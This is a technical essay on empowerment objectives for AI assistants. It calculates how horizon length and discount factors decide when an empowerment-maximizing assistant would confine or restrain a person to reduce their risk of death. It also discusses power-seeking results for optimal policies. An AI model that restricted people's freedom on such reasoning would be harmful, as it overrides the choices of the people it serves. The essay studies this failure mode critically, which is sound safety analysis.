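# How horizon length and discounting set the weight of survival in empowerment objectives

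## Empowerment, assistants that maximize it, and why death scores zero

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent can influence its own future. It is the most information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry into its future state. A mouse at a junction in a maze has more empowerment than one in a dead end, and a mouse in a trap has almost none. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* in 2005. They thought that death alone gives evolution too little feedback to shape behaviour, and suggested that a general drive towards situations with more options might help organisms survive.

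Robotics researchers later proposed a robot that maximizes the empowerment of the person it helps, rather than its own. Such an assistant does not need to know what the person wants. It has a reason to keep the person alive, because a dead person's empowerment is zero, and sometimes the surest way to keep someone alive is to limit what they can do. How much the assistant would limit the person depends on a few settings in the formula.

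### Measuring influence in bits

Suppose that a person flips a switch and a lamp across the room goes on or off. An observer who cannot see the switch, and thinks both positions equally likely, is uncertain between two outcomes. That is one bit of uncertainty, or entropy. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

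Here A is the action, S is the later state, H(S) is the uncertainty about that state before the observer knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A reliable switch gives one bit, a disconnected switch gives zero, and a switch that produces the wrong result 11% of the time gives about half a bit.

Mutual information also depends on how someone tends to act. Someone who never touches a switch sends no information through it, even if the switch works. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce. Klyubin and colleagues applied it to sequences of actions. The agent picks n actions in advance and carries them out without reacting to what happens. Its n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from that sequence to its sensor reading n time steps later. In this original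 definition, control that the agent cannot perceive does not count. Several later papers on assistants use the full state of the world instead of the sensor reading.

When every action has one certain result, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. The remaining term is largest when the agent makes all reachable states equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani show in *Empowerment* (2013) that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states.

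Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* gives the example of an agent on an endless square grid that can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put at each step. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

| Steps | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |

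Most of the longer sequences are redundant. Left-then-right ends in the same cell as right-then-left, and empowerment counts that cell once. Walls lower the score. In a dead end with one exit, the agent can only stay or leave, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Because the scale is logarithmic, halving the number of reachable states lowers empowerment by one bit, whatever the starting number.

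### Influence a person has and influence a person uses

Capacity is the influence an agent could have from a state if it chose its actions to maximize that influence. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the influence the agent's actions actually have under its policy, the rule it follows for choosing actions. The paper illustrates the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the top, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one that maximizes effective empowerment sets off down different trails.

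Potential and effective empowerment can differ greatly. On the open grid, one-step potential empowerment is 2.32 bits for everyone. A person who always walks north has an effective empowerment of zero, because the outcome is certain. A person who walks north half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other four actions has 2 bits.

Papers sometimes conflate effective and potential empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms. One agent has a key and gets the higher score even if it does not choose to leave. But the paper's formula computes mutual information under the agent's actual policy, so a key the agent never uses should add nothing to its score. The example fits potential empowerment better. The difference matters for an assistant because only potential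 empowerment gives it a reason to protect options the person never uses.

### A person's empowerment as an assistant's reward

Yang and colleagues give a plain formula for such an assistant. At every time step t it receives a reward equal to the person's effective empowerment over the next H steps, and it learns to maximize the expected value of

E(S₀) + γE(S₁) + γ²E(S₂) + …

where E(Sₜ) is the person's score at time t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Two different settings govern time here. H is the look-ahead horizon, which fixes how far into the future one empowerment score looks. The outer discount γ fixes how much the scores of later moments count: at γ = 0.9, a score ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

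*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds human empowerment, with an adjustable weight, to whatever other reward the assistant has. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed H with a random number of steps, with short look-aheads more likely than long ones. It also proves that, for a sufficiently long look-ahead, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well the person does at their own goals. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly and that the person can reach any state given enough time. Death breaks the second assumption, so the guarantee is of little help on the question of survival.

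*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed protecting people this way before these algorithms existed. It offered empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A robot would need to understand the word "harm" to obey that law, so Salge and Polani suggested three quantities it could compute instead. The robot's own empowerment stands in for self-preservation. The influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses stands in, loosely, for obedience. The human's empowerment, which the robot raises through its choice of actions, corresponds to Asimov's first law.

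In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, which lets the person walk past, but only when the person is near enough to the beam to pass it. They also describe a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion looks two steps ahead and maximizes a weighted sum of empowerment scores, including its own and the player's. The companion has no programmed instruction to rescue anyone, but when enemies threaten both of them, it first escapes its own death, since the player has health to spare, and then kills the enemy that threatens the player.

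In Neuroscience News' *Empowering Robots for Ethical Behavior*, Salge said that people do not want to be "oppressively protected by robots" and would rather live with robots that maintain their empowerment. Whether an empowerment objective achieves that aim is a quantitative question.

### Why death scores zero

An absorbing state is one the agent cannot leave, such as death or a crash that ends a simulated episode. Whatever the agent does there, the next state is the same, so only one future is reachable and empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. The general formula gives the same result because mutual information cannot exceed H(S), which is zero when the future state is certain. Klyubin and colleagues noted in a footnote about a predator in their maze that once the predator has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect and empowerment drops to zero. Salge and Polani count it as an advantage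 that the designer need not add a separate penalty for death.

The designer must still build death into the model of the world, and the footnote describes it as an assumption about what happens after the predator strikes. Other states also score zero. A simulated flight ends in an absorbing state whether it lands perfectly or crashes, and both final states get the same score. A living person whose hundred possible movements make no perceptible difference scores zero too. Salge and colleagues write that vanishing empowerment is equivalent to death "from the empowerment perspective". Being alive adds nothing to the score by itself; only what a living person can still bring about counts. A prisoner in total restraint scores higher than a corpse only if release is possible within the look-ahead, or at some later moment that the assistant also counts.

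An agent's empowerment is zero once it is dead, but while it is alive, death counts as one more outcome it can reach. Salge and Polani describe an agent that would like to have the option of jumping off a cliff, though it would never jump. Suppose an agent on the grid stands in the last row of cells before a drop, where one of its four moves is a fatal fall. Its one-step empowerment is still log₂ 5 bits. A railing that blocks the fatal move leaves four outcomes, or 2 bits. With two steps, the agent can reach nine safe cells plus death, which gives 3.32 bits. That is less than the 3.70 bits of open ground but more than the 3.17 bits available behind the railing. As long as the agent controls its movement perfectly, a single potential-empowerment score is never higher with the railing than without it.

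Salge and Polani note, however, that if the agent might slip, maximizing empowerment moves it away from the edge, because it can no longer be sure of staying alive. These objectives therefore protect against death for two reasons: the agent cannot rule out some deaths, and when the assistant adds up later scores, those after a death are zero.

### Trading freedom against risk

Suppose a person can reach any of 16 places in one step, which gives them 4 bits of empowerment. Now suppose they also face a hazard h, the probability of dying in one time step regardless of what they do. If they survive, their new location identifies the action they chose, but if they die, the outcome gives no information about it. Their empowerment is the probability-weighted average of 4 bits and 0 bits, which is 4(1 − h) bits. Suppose an assistant can remove the hazard by locking some doors, which leaves 8 places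 and 3 bits.

At a hazard of 1%, the free person scores 3.96 bits, so an assistant that compares only these one-step scores leaves the doors open. The two options tie at 25%. At 30%, the free person scores 2.8 bits and the assistant locks the doors.

The survival weight is the largest share of a living person's empowerment score that an assistant maximizing the objective would give up to remove a stated hazard. Here it equals the hazard, so the assistant would give up at most 1% of the person's score to remove a 1% risk of death. Protective pressure is the assistant's gain in score from restricting a person to lower their risk of death. In the example, it is −0.96 bits at a hazard of 1% and +0.2 bits at 30%. If a restriction removes the hazard entirely, the pressure is positive exactly when the restriction reduces the living person's score by a smaller share than the survival weight.

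The share of the score lost to confinement can understate how much a person loses. Halving the places someone can reach from 16 to 8 lowers their score by a quarter, from 4 bits to 3, but halving them from 1,024 to 512 lowers it by only a tenth, from 10 bits to 9. If confinement halves what people can reach, an assistant that scores them in bits will confine someone with many options at a lower risk of death than someone with few.

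The tension does not depend on channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reject capacity because it has no clear link to achieving goals and ignores human error. They instead measure how reliably a person can attain a wide range of possible goals, so that someone who can attain any of k different goals with certainty scores log₂ k bits. They hypothesize, without formal analysis, that a robot with this objective would still weigh the power a dangerous tool gives a person now against the power the person would lose later through injury, and would hand over the tool only if it believed harm was very unlikely. A smaller discount factor makes the robot give relatively more weight to near-term power, and at zero the later loss has no weight.

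Three settings determine how large the survival weight is in practice: the look-ahead horizon, the outer discount, and the estimator, which is the formula or learned model used when exact empowerment would take too much computation. Salge and Polani call the time horizon the "central free parameter". In their view, a robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would need a vastly longer horizon to accept a short-term restriction for a long-term benefit, as lawmakers do with environmental rules. Horizons that are too short or too long can also give different situations the same score. Salge and colleagues observe that with a one-step look-ahead, an agent in a room whose walls are a step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. With a look-ahead long enough to reach every cell of a maze from every other, all cells score the same.

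All of these horizons count time steps, so their duration depends on the length of a step. Ten steps last one second if each step is a tenth of a second, and ten days if each is a day. How dangerous a given hazard is also depends on step length. At a hazard of 1% per step, a person has a 55% chance of surviving sixty steps, which is an emergency if the steps are seconds but ordinary if they are years.

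## Calculation: how a fixed look-ahead weighs the risk of death

With a one-step look-ahead, the survival weight of a hazard equals the hazard itself. Over several steps, it depends on how long the danger lasts and whether the person can avoid it. The numerical examples below are original and apply standard channel-capacity results to very simple worlds. Unless stated otherwise, they compare single potential-empowerment scores and leave out the later scores that an assistant might add up.

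### Dangers the person cannot avoid

Suppose a person picks a sequence of n actions, and at every step they die with probability h whatever they do. The chance that they are alive at the end is (1 − h)ⁿ. If they are alive, their actions determine which of M distinguishable places they are in. If they are dead, the final state is the same whichever actions they picked.

Let A be the sequence of actions, S the final state, and D the answer to the question of whether the person is dead. Anyone who knows S also knows D, so the information that the actions carry splits into two parts:

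I(A; S) = I(A; D) + I(A; S | D)

The first part is zero, because the actions do not affect whether the person dies. The second is an average over the two cases. It is zero bits if the person is dead and at most log₂ M bits if they are alive, and they reach that maximum by making all M places equally likely. So

n-step empowerment = (1 − h)ⁿ · log₂ M

Communication engineers call this an erasure channel. *Fountain Codes under Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2017) describes a version in which a sender transmits one of q symbols, and the receiver gets either that symbol or a mark meaning "lost". Here the M places are the symbols and death is the mark.

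Under Klyubin's definition, the person chooses all n actions in advance. In this example, that restriction does not matter even though danger can strike halfway, because movement is perfectly reliable and the only thing the person could learn on the way is that they are still alive. *Asymptotics of Input-Constrained Erasure Channel Capacity* (2016) states a related theorem that feedback does not raise the capacity of a repeatedly used erasure channel if the sender can use any symbols.

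The formula assumes that death erases all information about the person's earlier actions. This holds if the score depends on what the person senses, since a dead person senses nothing. If the score instead uses the full state of the world, including where the body lies, the place of death gives some information about those actions, and death lowers the score by less than the formula implies. A designer who wants death to score as a complete loss has to merge all the dead states into one.

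Without the hazard, the person would score log₂ M. The survival weight is therefore 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, which is the probability of dying within the look-ahead. For small risks this is close to n times h, so doubling the horizon roughly doubles the weight. On the open grid, where n steps give access to 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, a hazard of 1% per step has these effects:

| Look-ahead | Reachable cells | Score without hazard | Score with hazard | Survival weight | Smallest safe area that scores higher |
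|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 25 | 4.64 bits | 4.51 bits | 3% | 23 cells |
| 12 steps | 313 | 8.29 bits | 7.35 bits | 11% | 163 cells |
| 100 steps | 20,201 | 14.30 bits | 5.24 bits | 63% | 38 cells |

The last column gives the smallest area to which an assistant would confine the person if doing so removed the hazard completely. With a look-ahead of three steps, the assistant would take away at most two of the 25 cells the person could otherwise reach. With 100 steps, it would confine them to as few as 38 of more than 20,000.

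The numbers in that column are so lopsided because the score is the chance of survival multiplied by the logarithm of the number of options. Halving the chance of survival halves the score, and the number of options has to be squared to make up for it. For example, a person with 256 places to go and a 50% chance of surviving scores 4 bits, the same as a person with 16 places to go and no risk of death.

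A single moment of danger with a 1% risk of death lowers the score by 1%, whether the look-ahead is three steps or 100. A continuing danger weighs more under a longer look-ahead, because more of it falls within the steps counted. A danger that can occur only after the last step has no weight.

When the danger is brief, however, the horizon changes how much the restriction lowers the score. Suppose an assistant can hold the person still for one step while the danger passes, and then let go. With a three-step look-ahead, losing that step of movement cuts the reachable cells from 25 to 13 and the score by 20%, so the assistant holds the person only if the risk of death is above 20%. The threshold falls to 2.9% with a look-ahead of 12 steps and 0.2% with 100 steps. These figures fit Salge and Polani's remark that a robot needs a long horizon before it will accept a short restriction for a later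 benefit.

### Dangers the person can choose

Now suppose that only some of the options are dangerous. A person has M safe options, each leading to a different place, and M′ risky options, each of which leads to a place of its own with probability p and otherwise kills them. A climber who can take either the path or the cliff face is in roughly this position.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the rule for such cases in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If noise never causes a symbol from one group to be mistaken for a symbol from another, and the groups have capacities C₁ and C₂ when used alone, the capacity of the whole set is

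C = log₂(2^C₁ + 2^C₂)

The safe options have a capacity of log₂ M. The risky ones form an erasure channel with a capacity of p · log₂ M′. An observer can always tell the groups apart afterward, because they lead to different places and only the risky options lead to death. The person's empowerment is therefore

C = log₂(M + M′ᵖ)

With 16 safe options, 16 risky ones and a 90% chance of surviving each risky one, the score is 4.81 bits. An assistant that blocked the risky options would remove every risk of death but lower the score to 4 bits. Making the risky options safe would instead raise it to 5 bits.

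The result does not depend on these numbers. If every risky option is certain to kill, p is zero, M′ᵖ is 1, and the score is still log₂(M + 1), as it was for the agent at the edge of the drop. Extra options can never lower capacity, because the calculation can give them a probability of zero. In the example, Shannon's rule for the best mix instead gives the risky options a total probability of 43%, which means a 4.3% chance of death. The score is 4.81 bits whether or not the person behaves this way.

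*Information Theory and Coding Homework 7* (EPFL, 2012) asks students to combine two channels, neither of which can carry information alone, and to explain why the combination has positive capacity. The capacity is one bit, because the sender's choice of channel is itself a message. By the same calculation, a prisoner who cannot move but could choose to die has as much empowerment as a person who can only turn a light on or off, which is one bit.

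*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) includes a small computed example of this kind. Its world has two actions and three states, one of which is an absorbing "dead" state. From one of the living states, the agent has two possible outcomes at every look-ahead from one step to five. The published figures match a state with one safe action and one fatal action. In that case, only one of the 32 possible five-step sequences would keep the agent alive, yet its potential empowerment is still one bit.

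Jung and colleagues regard this as a strength of the measure. They compare it with the mutual information of an agent that picks all sequences equally often. That value drops from two effective outcomes at one step to 1.14 at five, because nearly all the sequences end in the same death. Potential empowerment ignores duplicate sequences and still counts two outcomes. For an assistant that is supposed to keep someone alive, this property is a weakness, because a state with one narrow way to survive scores no lower than a state in which survival is easy. Removing the fatal action here would not help either, because the agent would then have only one possible future and would score zero, the same as a dead agent.

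Salge and colleagues write that maximizing empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". The calculations support this for dangers that a person cannot escape, but they do not support the broader claim that empowerment always favours protection. The score depends much more on whether the person can decline a danger than on how deadly it is. A 1% risk of death in everything a person does can justify confining them, while the option of attempting a stunt that kills 99 people out of 100 slightly raises their score.

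That verdict may be right for a competent adult who likes climbing, but it is plainly wrong for a toddler beside a swimming pool. Capacity is calculated as if the person can always pick the safe option if they want to, and the toddler may not know which option is safe.

Most real dangers are partly avoidable. For the agent at the edge of the drop, a railing lowered the one-step score from 2.32 bits to 2. Suppose now that each of its four safe moves ends in a fatal slip with probability e, and that the railing would prevent slips as well as jumps. The score without the railing becomes

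log₂(1 + 4 · 2^(−H(e)/(1 − e)))

where H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a slip occurs. This falls below 2 bits once the chance of a slip passes about 7.5%, and from then on the railing raises the score. With 16 safe moves instead of four, the threshold is about 1.2%, because the option of dying adds only 0.09 bits to a score that is already 4 bits.

Effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does, can also favour blocking an avoidable danger. In the earlier example, the person has 16 safe and 16 risky options. If they take a risky one with probability q and choose evenly within each group, their score is 4 + H(q) − 0.4q bits. Blocking the risky options gives them 4 bits if they then choose evenly among the safe ones, which is an improvement only if they would otherwise take risks more than about 93% of the time. An assistant with this objective would therefore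 block the cliff only for people who nearly always choose to climb it, who presumably value it more than occasional climbers do.

### When every living state scores the same

The open grid never ends, so a longer look-ahead always brings new cells within reach. Most simulated worlds, however, are finite. Salge and colleagues mapped the empowerment of every cell in one such world, a maze of 10 by 10 cells, at several horizons. The agent has the same five moves as on the open grid, but walls block some of them.

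The one-step map depends only on the walls right next to the agent and can contain at most five different values. At five steps, the scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, for 11 to 46 reachable cells, and the map shows which parts of the maze are central. Ji and colleagues have since proved a general version of this link between high potential empowerment and central states. At 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has the same score of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

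Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that can reach everything has no reason to prefer one place over another, just as all-powerful gods would find nothing worth choosing and would have to act through limited mortals. All cells also score alike if the agent can perceive too much. For example, if it remembers every action it took, every action sequence leads to a different perceived state.

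*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in its own grid world. The maps for one, three and five steps vary from cell to cell, but the map for 32 steps is mostly uniform. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of large horizons and proposes a discounted sum over many horizons instead.

In the maze of Salge and colleagues, a longer look-ahead removes the loss from being in a worse cell but increases the loss from death. At five steps, moving a person from the best cell to the worst lowers their score by 37%, so an assistant would do it only to spare them a risk of death greater than 37%. At 100 steps, the move does not lower their score, so any risk of death justifies it. By then, the gap between a living person's score and a dead person's has grown to the full 6.64 bits.

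At long horizons, death has the most effect on the score, but other permanent losses still lower it. Saturation erases only the differences between places that a person can travel between within the horizon. If an assistant locks someone into half of the maze for good, that person can reach only 50 cells however far ahead the assistant looks, which lowers their score by one bit, or 15%. With a long look-ahead, the score therefore no longer depends on where people are or how long they have to wait, but it still depends somewhat on whether they can ever get out. The assistant would give up 63% of the score to remove a hazard of 1% per step over 100 steps, so a 15% loss would not stop it from locking the person in to remove that hazard.

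A milder version of the same problem arises in an endless world. When an assistant halves a person's options, the person loses one bit. On the open grid, that bit is 22% of the score at three steps, 12% at 12 steps and 7% at 100. A longer look-ahead increases the share of the score lost to a continuing danger and reduces the share lost when options are halved.

A short look-ahead avoids saturation but misses whatever lies beyond it. Salge and colleagues describe experiments by Anthony and colleagues in which an agent can push a box around a grid. When the agent can't reach the box within n steps, the box has no effect on the agent's score. Likewise, an agent with a five-step look-ahead would score the same on a safe plain as on one with a pit six steps away, until it moved closer to the pit.

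### Objections to fixed horizons

The designer chooses the horizon that sets the survival weight, and the definition of empowerment does not determine which horizon is right. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon, which takes no account of how much the agent discounts the future. In the open grid, the same person, facing the same hazard with the same options, should give up 3% of their score to be safe under one horizon and 63% under another.

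Letting the horizon grow without limit does not always avoid the choice of horizon. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the score depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges. A simple case is a night guard who must spend every odd step in one of four rooms and every even step in the corridor. Starting from the corridor, the guard has 2 bits of empowerment at every odd horizon and zero at every even one. An assistant with an even look-ahead would therefore give the guard a score of zero whether the guard was alive or dead.

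The example is somewhat artificial because the guard can't stay in a room. If staying were allowed, every place reachable after n steps would still be reachable after n + 1. In a finite world without chance, the number of reachable places would then never fall, and the score would settle at a limit, as it does in the maze. But that limit is the flat map, which is of little use for choosing between living states.

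Turner and colleagues also point out that empowerment counts only final states. They compare two worlds in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a later one. In one, the agent can choose the two states independently, while in the other, the first choice settles the second. Every n-step score is the same in both, although the agent clearly has more control in the first world. For an assistant, a person's freedom before the last step therefore counts only if it changes where they can end up. This also explains why a long look-ahead penalizes temporary restraint so little.

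They suggest that a measure of influence over whole trajectories might fix these faults, but they prefer a different quantity called POWER. It measures how well an agent could do from a given state if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions and excluding the reward for the starting state. POWER has a well-defined limit as the agent comes to value the distant future as much as the present.

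POWER also scores death differently from empowerment. In one of the paper's examples, every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. A state in which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3. An inescapable terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, since the agent still collects that state's reward. Moving from the first to the second reduces the agent's POWER by a quarter and its empowerment to zero. Death therefore scores zero under empowerment because empowerment measures influence in bits, and other measures of control need not score it that way.

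Empowerment and POWER are still related. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) conjectures that in a deterministic world with an absorbing state, a function of n-step empowerment gives a lower bound on POWER. POWER also does not remove the incentive to survive. Turner and colleagues prove that when agents care only about their long-run average reward, most reward functions lead them to avoid terminal states. They illustrate this with the game *Pac-Man*, where the player can do more by staying alive than by running into a ghost, whatever earns points.

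If some hazard is always present, the chance of surviving n steps shrinks towards zero as n grows, and every score eventually shrinks with it. On the open grid with a hazard of 1%, the score peaks at 8.05 bits at 27 steps, then falls to 5.24 bits at 100 steps and below a thousandth of a bit at 1,000, where a living person scores almost the same as a dead one. An assistant that maximized only this score would still choose the safer of two options, because even a tiny difference in score would decide its choice. An assistant that adds the person's empowerment to some other reward with a fixed weight, as *AvE* proposes, would have almost no reason to protect the person.

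## Calculation: three places where a discount factor enters

A fixed look-ahead scores only the state after exactly n steps. Discounting spreads the weight over many moments, and papers on empowerment use it in three places. Some draw the length of the look-ahead at random. Others add up the scores for several fixed look-aheads, with less weight on the longer ones. The third place is the outer discount, which is applied afterward, when an assistant adds up a person's scores over time. It usually has the largest effect on the survival weight.

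Papers often use γ for more than one of these discounts. Here, g is the discount in a random look-ahead, λ is the discount across several look-aheads, and γ is the outer discount. The worked numbers are illustrations that rest on very simple assumptions and do not describe any real person or system.

### A look-ahead of random length

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and in the work of Ji and colleagues, the look-ahead ends with probability 1 − g before each step. The chance that it ends after exactly t steps is

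P(t) = (1 − g)gᵗ, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Its average length is g/(1 − g) steps, which is one step at g = 0.5, nine at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. The score is the information that a person's choice A carries into S₊, the state at the moment when the look-ahead ends:

I(A; S₊)

*Learning to Assist Humans* treats the choice as the single action the person takes now, and its score is effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues instead treat the choice as a "skill", a whole way of behaving that can react to events as they happen. They take the maximum over all possible sets of skills, which gives potential empowerment.

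One of the paper's proofs uses a world in which an agent picks one of K places, gets there in one step and stays. The score is g · log₂ K, because with probability 1 − g the look-ahead ends before the agent has moved. With 16 places and g = 0.9, that is 3.6 bits. If the agent also has a 1% chance of dying at each step, the final state identifies its choice only if it has moved and is still alive, so the score drops to 3.27 bits and the survival weight is 9%.

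A random look-ahead gives about the same survival weight as a fixed one of similar length when risks are small, but less when they are large. At g = 0.99, the survival weight of the 1% hazard is 50%, compared with 63% for a fixed look-ahead of 100 steps. At g = 0.999, it is 91%, compared with more than 99.99% for a fixed 1,000 steps. Even when the average look-ahead is very long, some look-aheads are short, and the person is likely to survive them. A living person's score therefore stays well above zero at horizons where a fixed look-ahead would bring it close to zero.

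The choice of g also changes which living states score highest. Ji and colleagues computed potential empowerment in an 8-by-8 grid divided by walls with a narrow doorway. At g = 0.5, the doorway and the middle of each side all scored highly. At g = 0.95, the doorway scored highest.

The reason is travel time. If an agent heads for a cell d steps away and stays there, the probability that it is there when the look-ahead ends is gᵈ. For a cell five steps away, that is 3% at g = 0.5 and 77% at g = 0.95. The far side of the wall therefore hardly affects the score of an agent in the middle of a room at g = 0.5, but it does at g = 0.95, and both sides are quickest to reach from the doorway. Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that makes repeated attempts to hit a future state, each ending at a random time. The agent's potential empowerment equals the average saving in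 attempts, on a logarithmic scale, from sticking to one suitable skill instead of drawing a new one each time.

A fixed look-ahead of 19 steps would be long enough to cross most grids of this size, so the map would be nearly flat. With a random look-ahead of the same average length, the map keeps its peak because getting somewhere sooner still raises the score. The map still flattens eventually, because travel time matters less as g approaches 1.

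For an assistant, then, a larger g has two opposing effects. It raises the survival weight of a continuing danger, but it also makes the other room count toward the score, so locking the door lowers the score. At g = 0.5, an assistant could lock the door on someone in the middle of a room with almost no reduction in the score.

### A weighted sum of several look-aheads

Schneider and colleagues keep fixed look-aheads but combine many of them. If Eₙ(s) is the n-step potential empowerment of state s, their "discounted empowerment" is

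E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + … + λᴴEₙ(s), with n = H + 1

The paper sets λ to 0.95 and H to 32, so the one-step score counts about five times as much as the 32-step score, and the average look-ahead, weighted by λ, is 12.6 steps. In a small grid, the long look-aheads contribute nearly the same amount in every cell, but the contributions of the short ones still differ between cells, so the map does not become uniform.

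Each term in this sum scores the state after a known number of steps, whereas a random look-ahead scores S₊, the state at an unknown moment, and so mostly counts influence that lasts. Suppose a person sets a lamp to blink and can choose only whether it is on at odd or even steps. At any known step, the lamp's state reveals the choice, so every fixed look-ahead gives one bit and the weighted sum counts all of them. At a random moment with g = 0.95, the lamp is almost equally likely to be on whichever option the person chose, and the score is less than a thousandth of a bit.

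Suppose a person has the same number of options at every look-ahead and faces an unavoidable hazard of 1% per step. With the settings of Schneider and colleagues, the weighted sum has a survival weight of 11.5%, close to that of a single 12-step look-ahead. A fixed 32-step look-ahead would give 28%. In this case, the weighted sum keeps the differences between living states and gives survival less weight than the long horizon it replaces.

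Schneider and colleagues designed the sum to prepare an agent for tasks it has not yet seen, not to promote survival. In their grid world, an agent first learns to seek cells with high empowerment, and then learns to reach a particular goal. Episodes last 32 steps, and the agent can move in four directions or wait. For the simpler learning algorithms, they repeated the second stage for every possible goal, in 835 training runs per algorithm.

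With REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm, agents that had gone through the first stage needed less data to learn the second than agents that started from scratch. The benefit shrank when the look-ahead was too short or too long. The weighted sum did well without horizon tuning. The gains were smaller for an actor-critic method, and PPO, a widely used algorithm that already has ways to reduce noise in learning, showed no clear improvement. DQN, which learns the value of each action, learned faster and ended up performing better. A first stage with a five-step look-ahead also helped REINFORCE in a version of the grid where the agent slipped sideways 20% of the time.

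Schneider and colleagues report that performance depended strongly on n but hardly on λ, so they could use λ = 0.95 throughout. That finding probably does not carry over to survival, because nothing in their grid could kill the agent. In the example with a 1% hazard, the survival weight is 2% at λ = 0.5, 11.5% at 0.95 and 15% at 1. Values of λ that work equally well for learning to navigate could therefore lead an assistant to treat danger very differently.

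### Adding up scores over time

The outer sum adds up the person's scores at successive moments, with later ones discounted by γ. Suppose that the person scores the same E bits at every moment while alive and zero once dead, and that the hazard is h at every step. The chance that they are alive after t steps is (1 − h)ᵗ. The expected sum is

without the hazard: E + γE + γ²E + … = E/(1 − γ)

with the hazard: E + γ(1 − h)E + γ²(1 − h)²E + … = E/(1 − γ(1 − h))

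Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the sum that survives the hazard. It simplifies if T stands for γ/(1 − γ):

share that remains = 1/(1 + hT)

survival weight = hT/(1 + hT)

T is the combined weight of all later moments relative to the present one, and it equals 99 when γ = 0.99. When hT = 1, the assistant would permanently give up half of the person's score to remove the hazard h.

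This calculation leaves out the danger within each look-ahead. If every score looks n steps ahead, the hazard also multiplies each living score by (1 − h)ⁿ, as it did in the calculation for a single score. The survival weight is then

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ/(1 + hT)

For a hazard of 0.1% per step, the results are:

| Outer discount γ | T | Outer sum alone | With 1-step look-ahead | With 10-step look-ahead | With 100-step look-ahead |
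|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 17.7% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 91% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.8% |

At γ = 0.999, shortening the look-ahead from ten steps to one lowers the survival weight from 50.5% to 50.0%. Lowering γ to 0.99 while keeping the look-ahead at ten steps lowers the weight to 9.9%. A designer who shortens only the look-ahead to reduce overprotection will therefore see almost no change if the assistant still plans far ahead.

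For small risks, the survival weight is roughly h(n + T), so it depends mostly on the longer of the two spans. The look-ahead matters when the outer discount is steep. At γ = 0.9, shortening the look-ahead from 100 steps to one reduces the survival weight from 10.3% to 1.0%.

Both *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and Ji and colleagues use the same γ for the random look-ahead and for the outer sum. The hazard therefore reduces the total twice, within each score and across scores, leaving about 1/(1 + hT)² of it. At γ = 0.999 and a hazard of 0.1%, the survival weight is about 75% instead of 50%. Lowering γ in such a design shortens both the look-ahead and the span of the outer sum.

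*Learning to Assist Humans* also tests the outer discount separately. Its standard assistant used an outer discount of 0.9, and a "greedy" version used zero, so it always took the action with the best immediate score. The greedy version was far worse at helping. Setting the outer discount to zero would remove its contribution to the survival weight, but the assistant seems to need some planning ahead to be useful at all. At 0.9, the contribution is still small unless the hazard is large.

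### Brief dangers, other dangers and endings

The formula changes if the person faces a risk p of dying in the next step and none after that. This risk lowers the outer sum by a fraction γp, which is never more than p, however close γ is to 1. A permanent restriction that avoids a single 1% risk is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the score by less than 1%.

If the assistant can instead remove the danger with a temporary restriction that takes away a share r of the person's score for one step, the loss is rE now and the gain is pTE later. Protective pressure is therefore positive whenever r is less than pT. A 1% risk justifies taking up to 9% of the score for that step at γ = 0.9, and up to 99% at γ = 0.99. A patient assistant would thus restrain someone almost completely over a small risk, as long as it could release them soon afterward.

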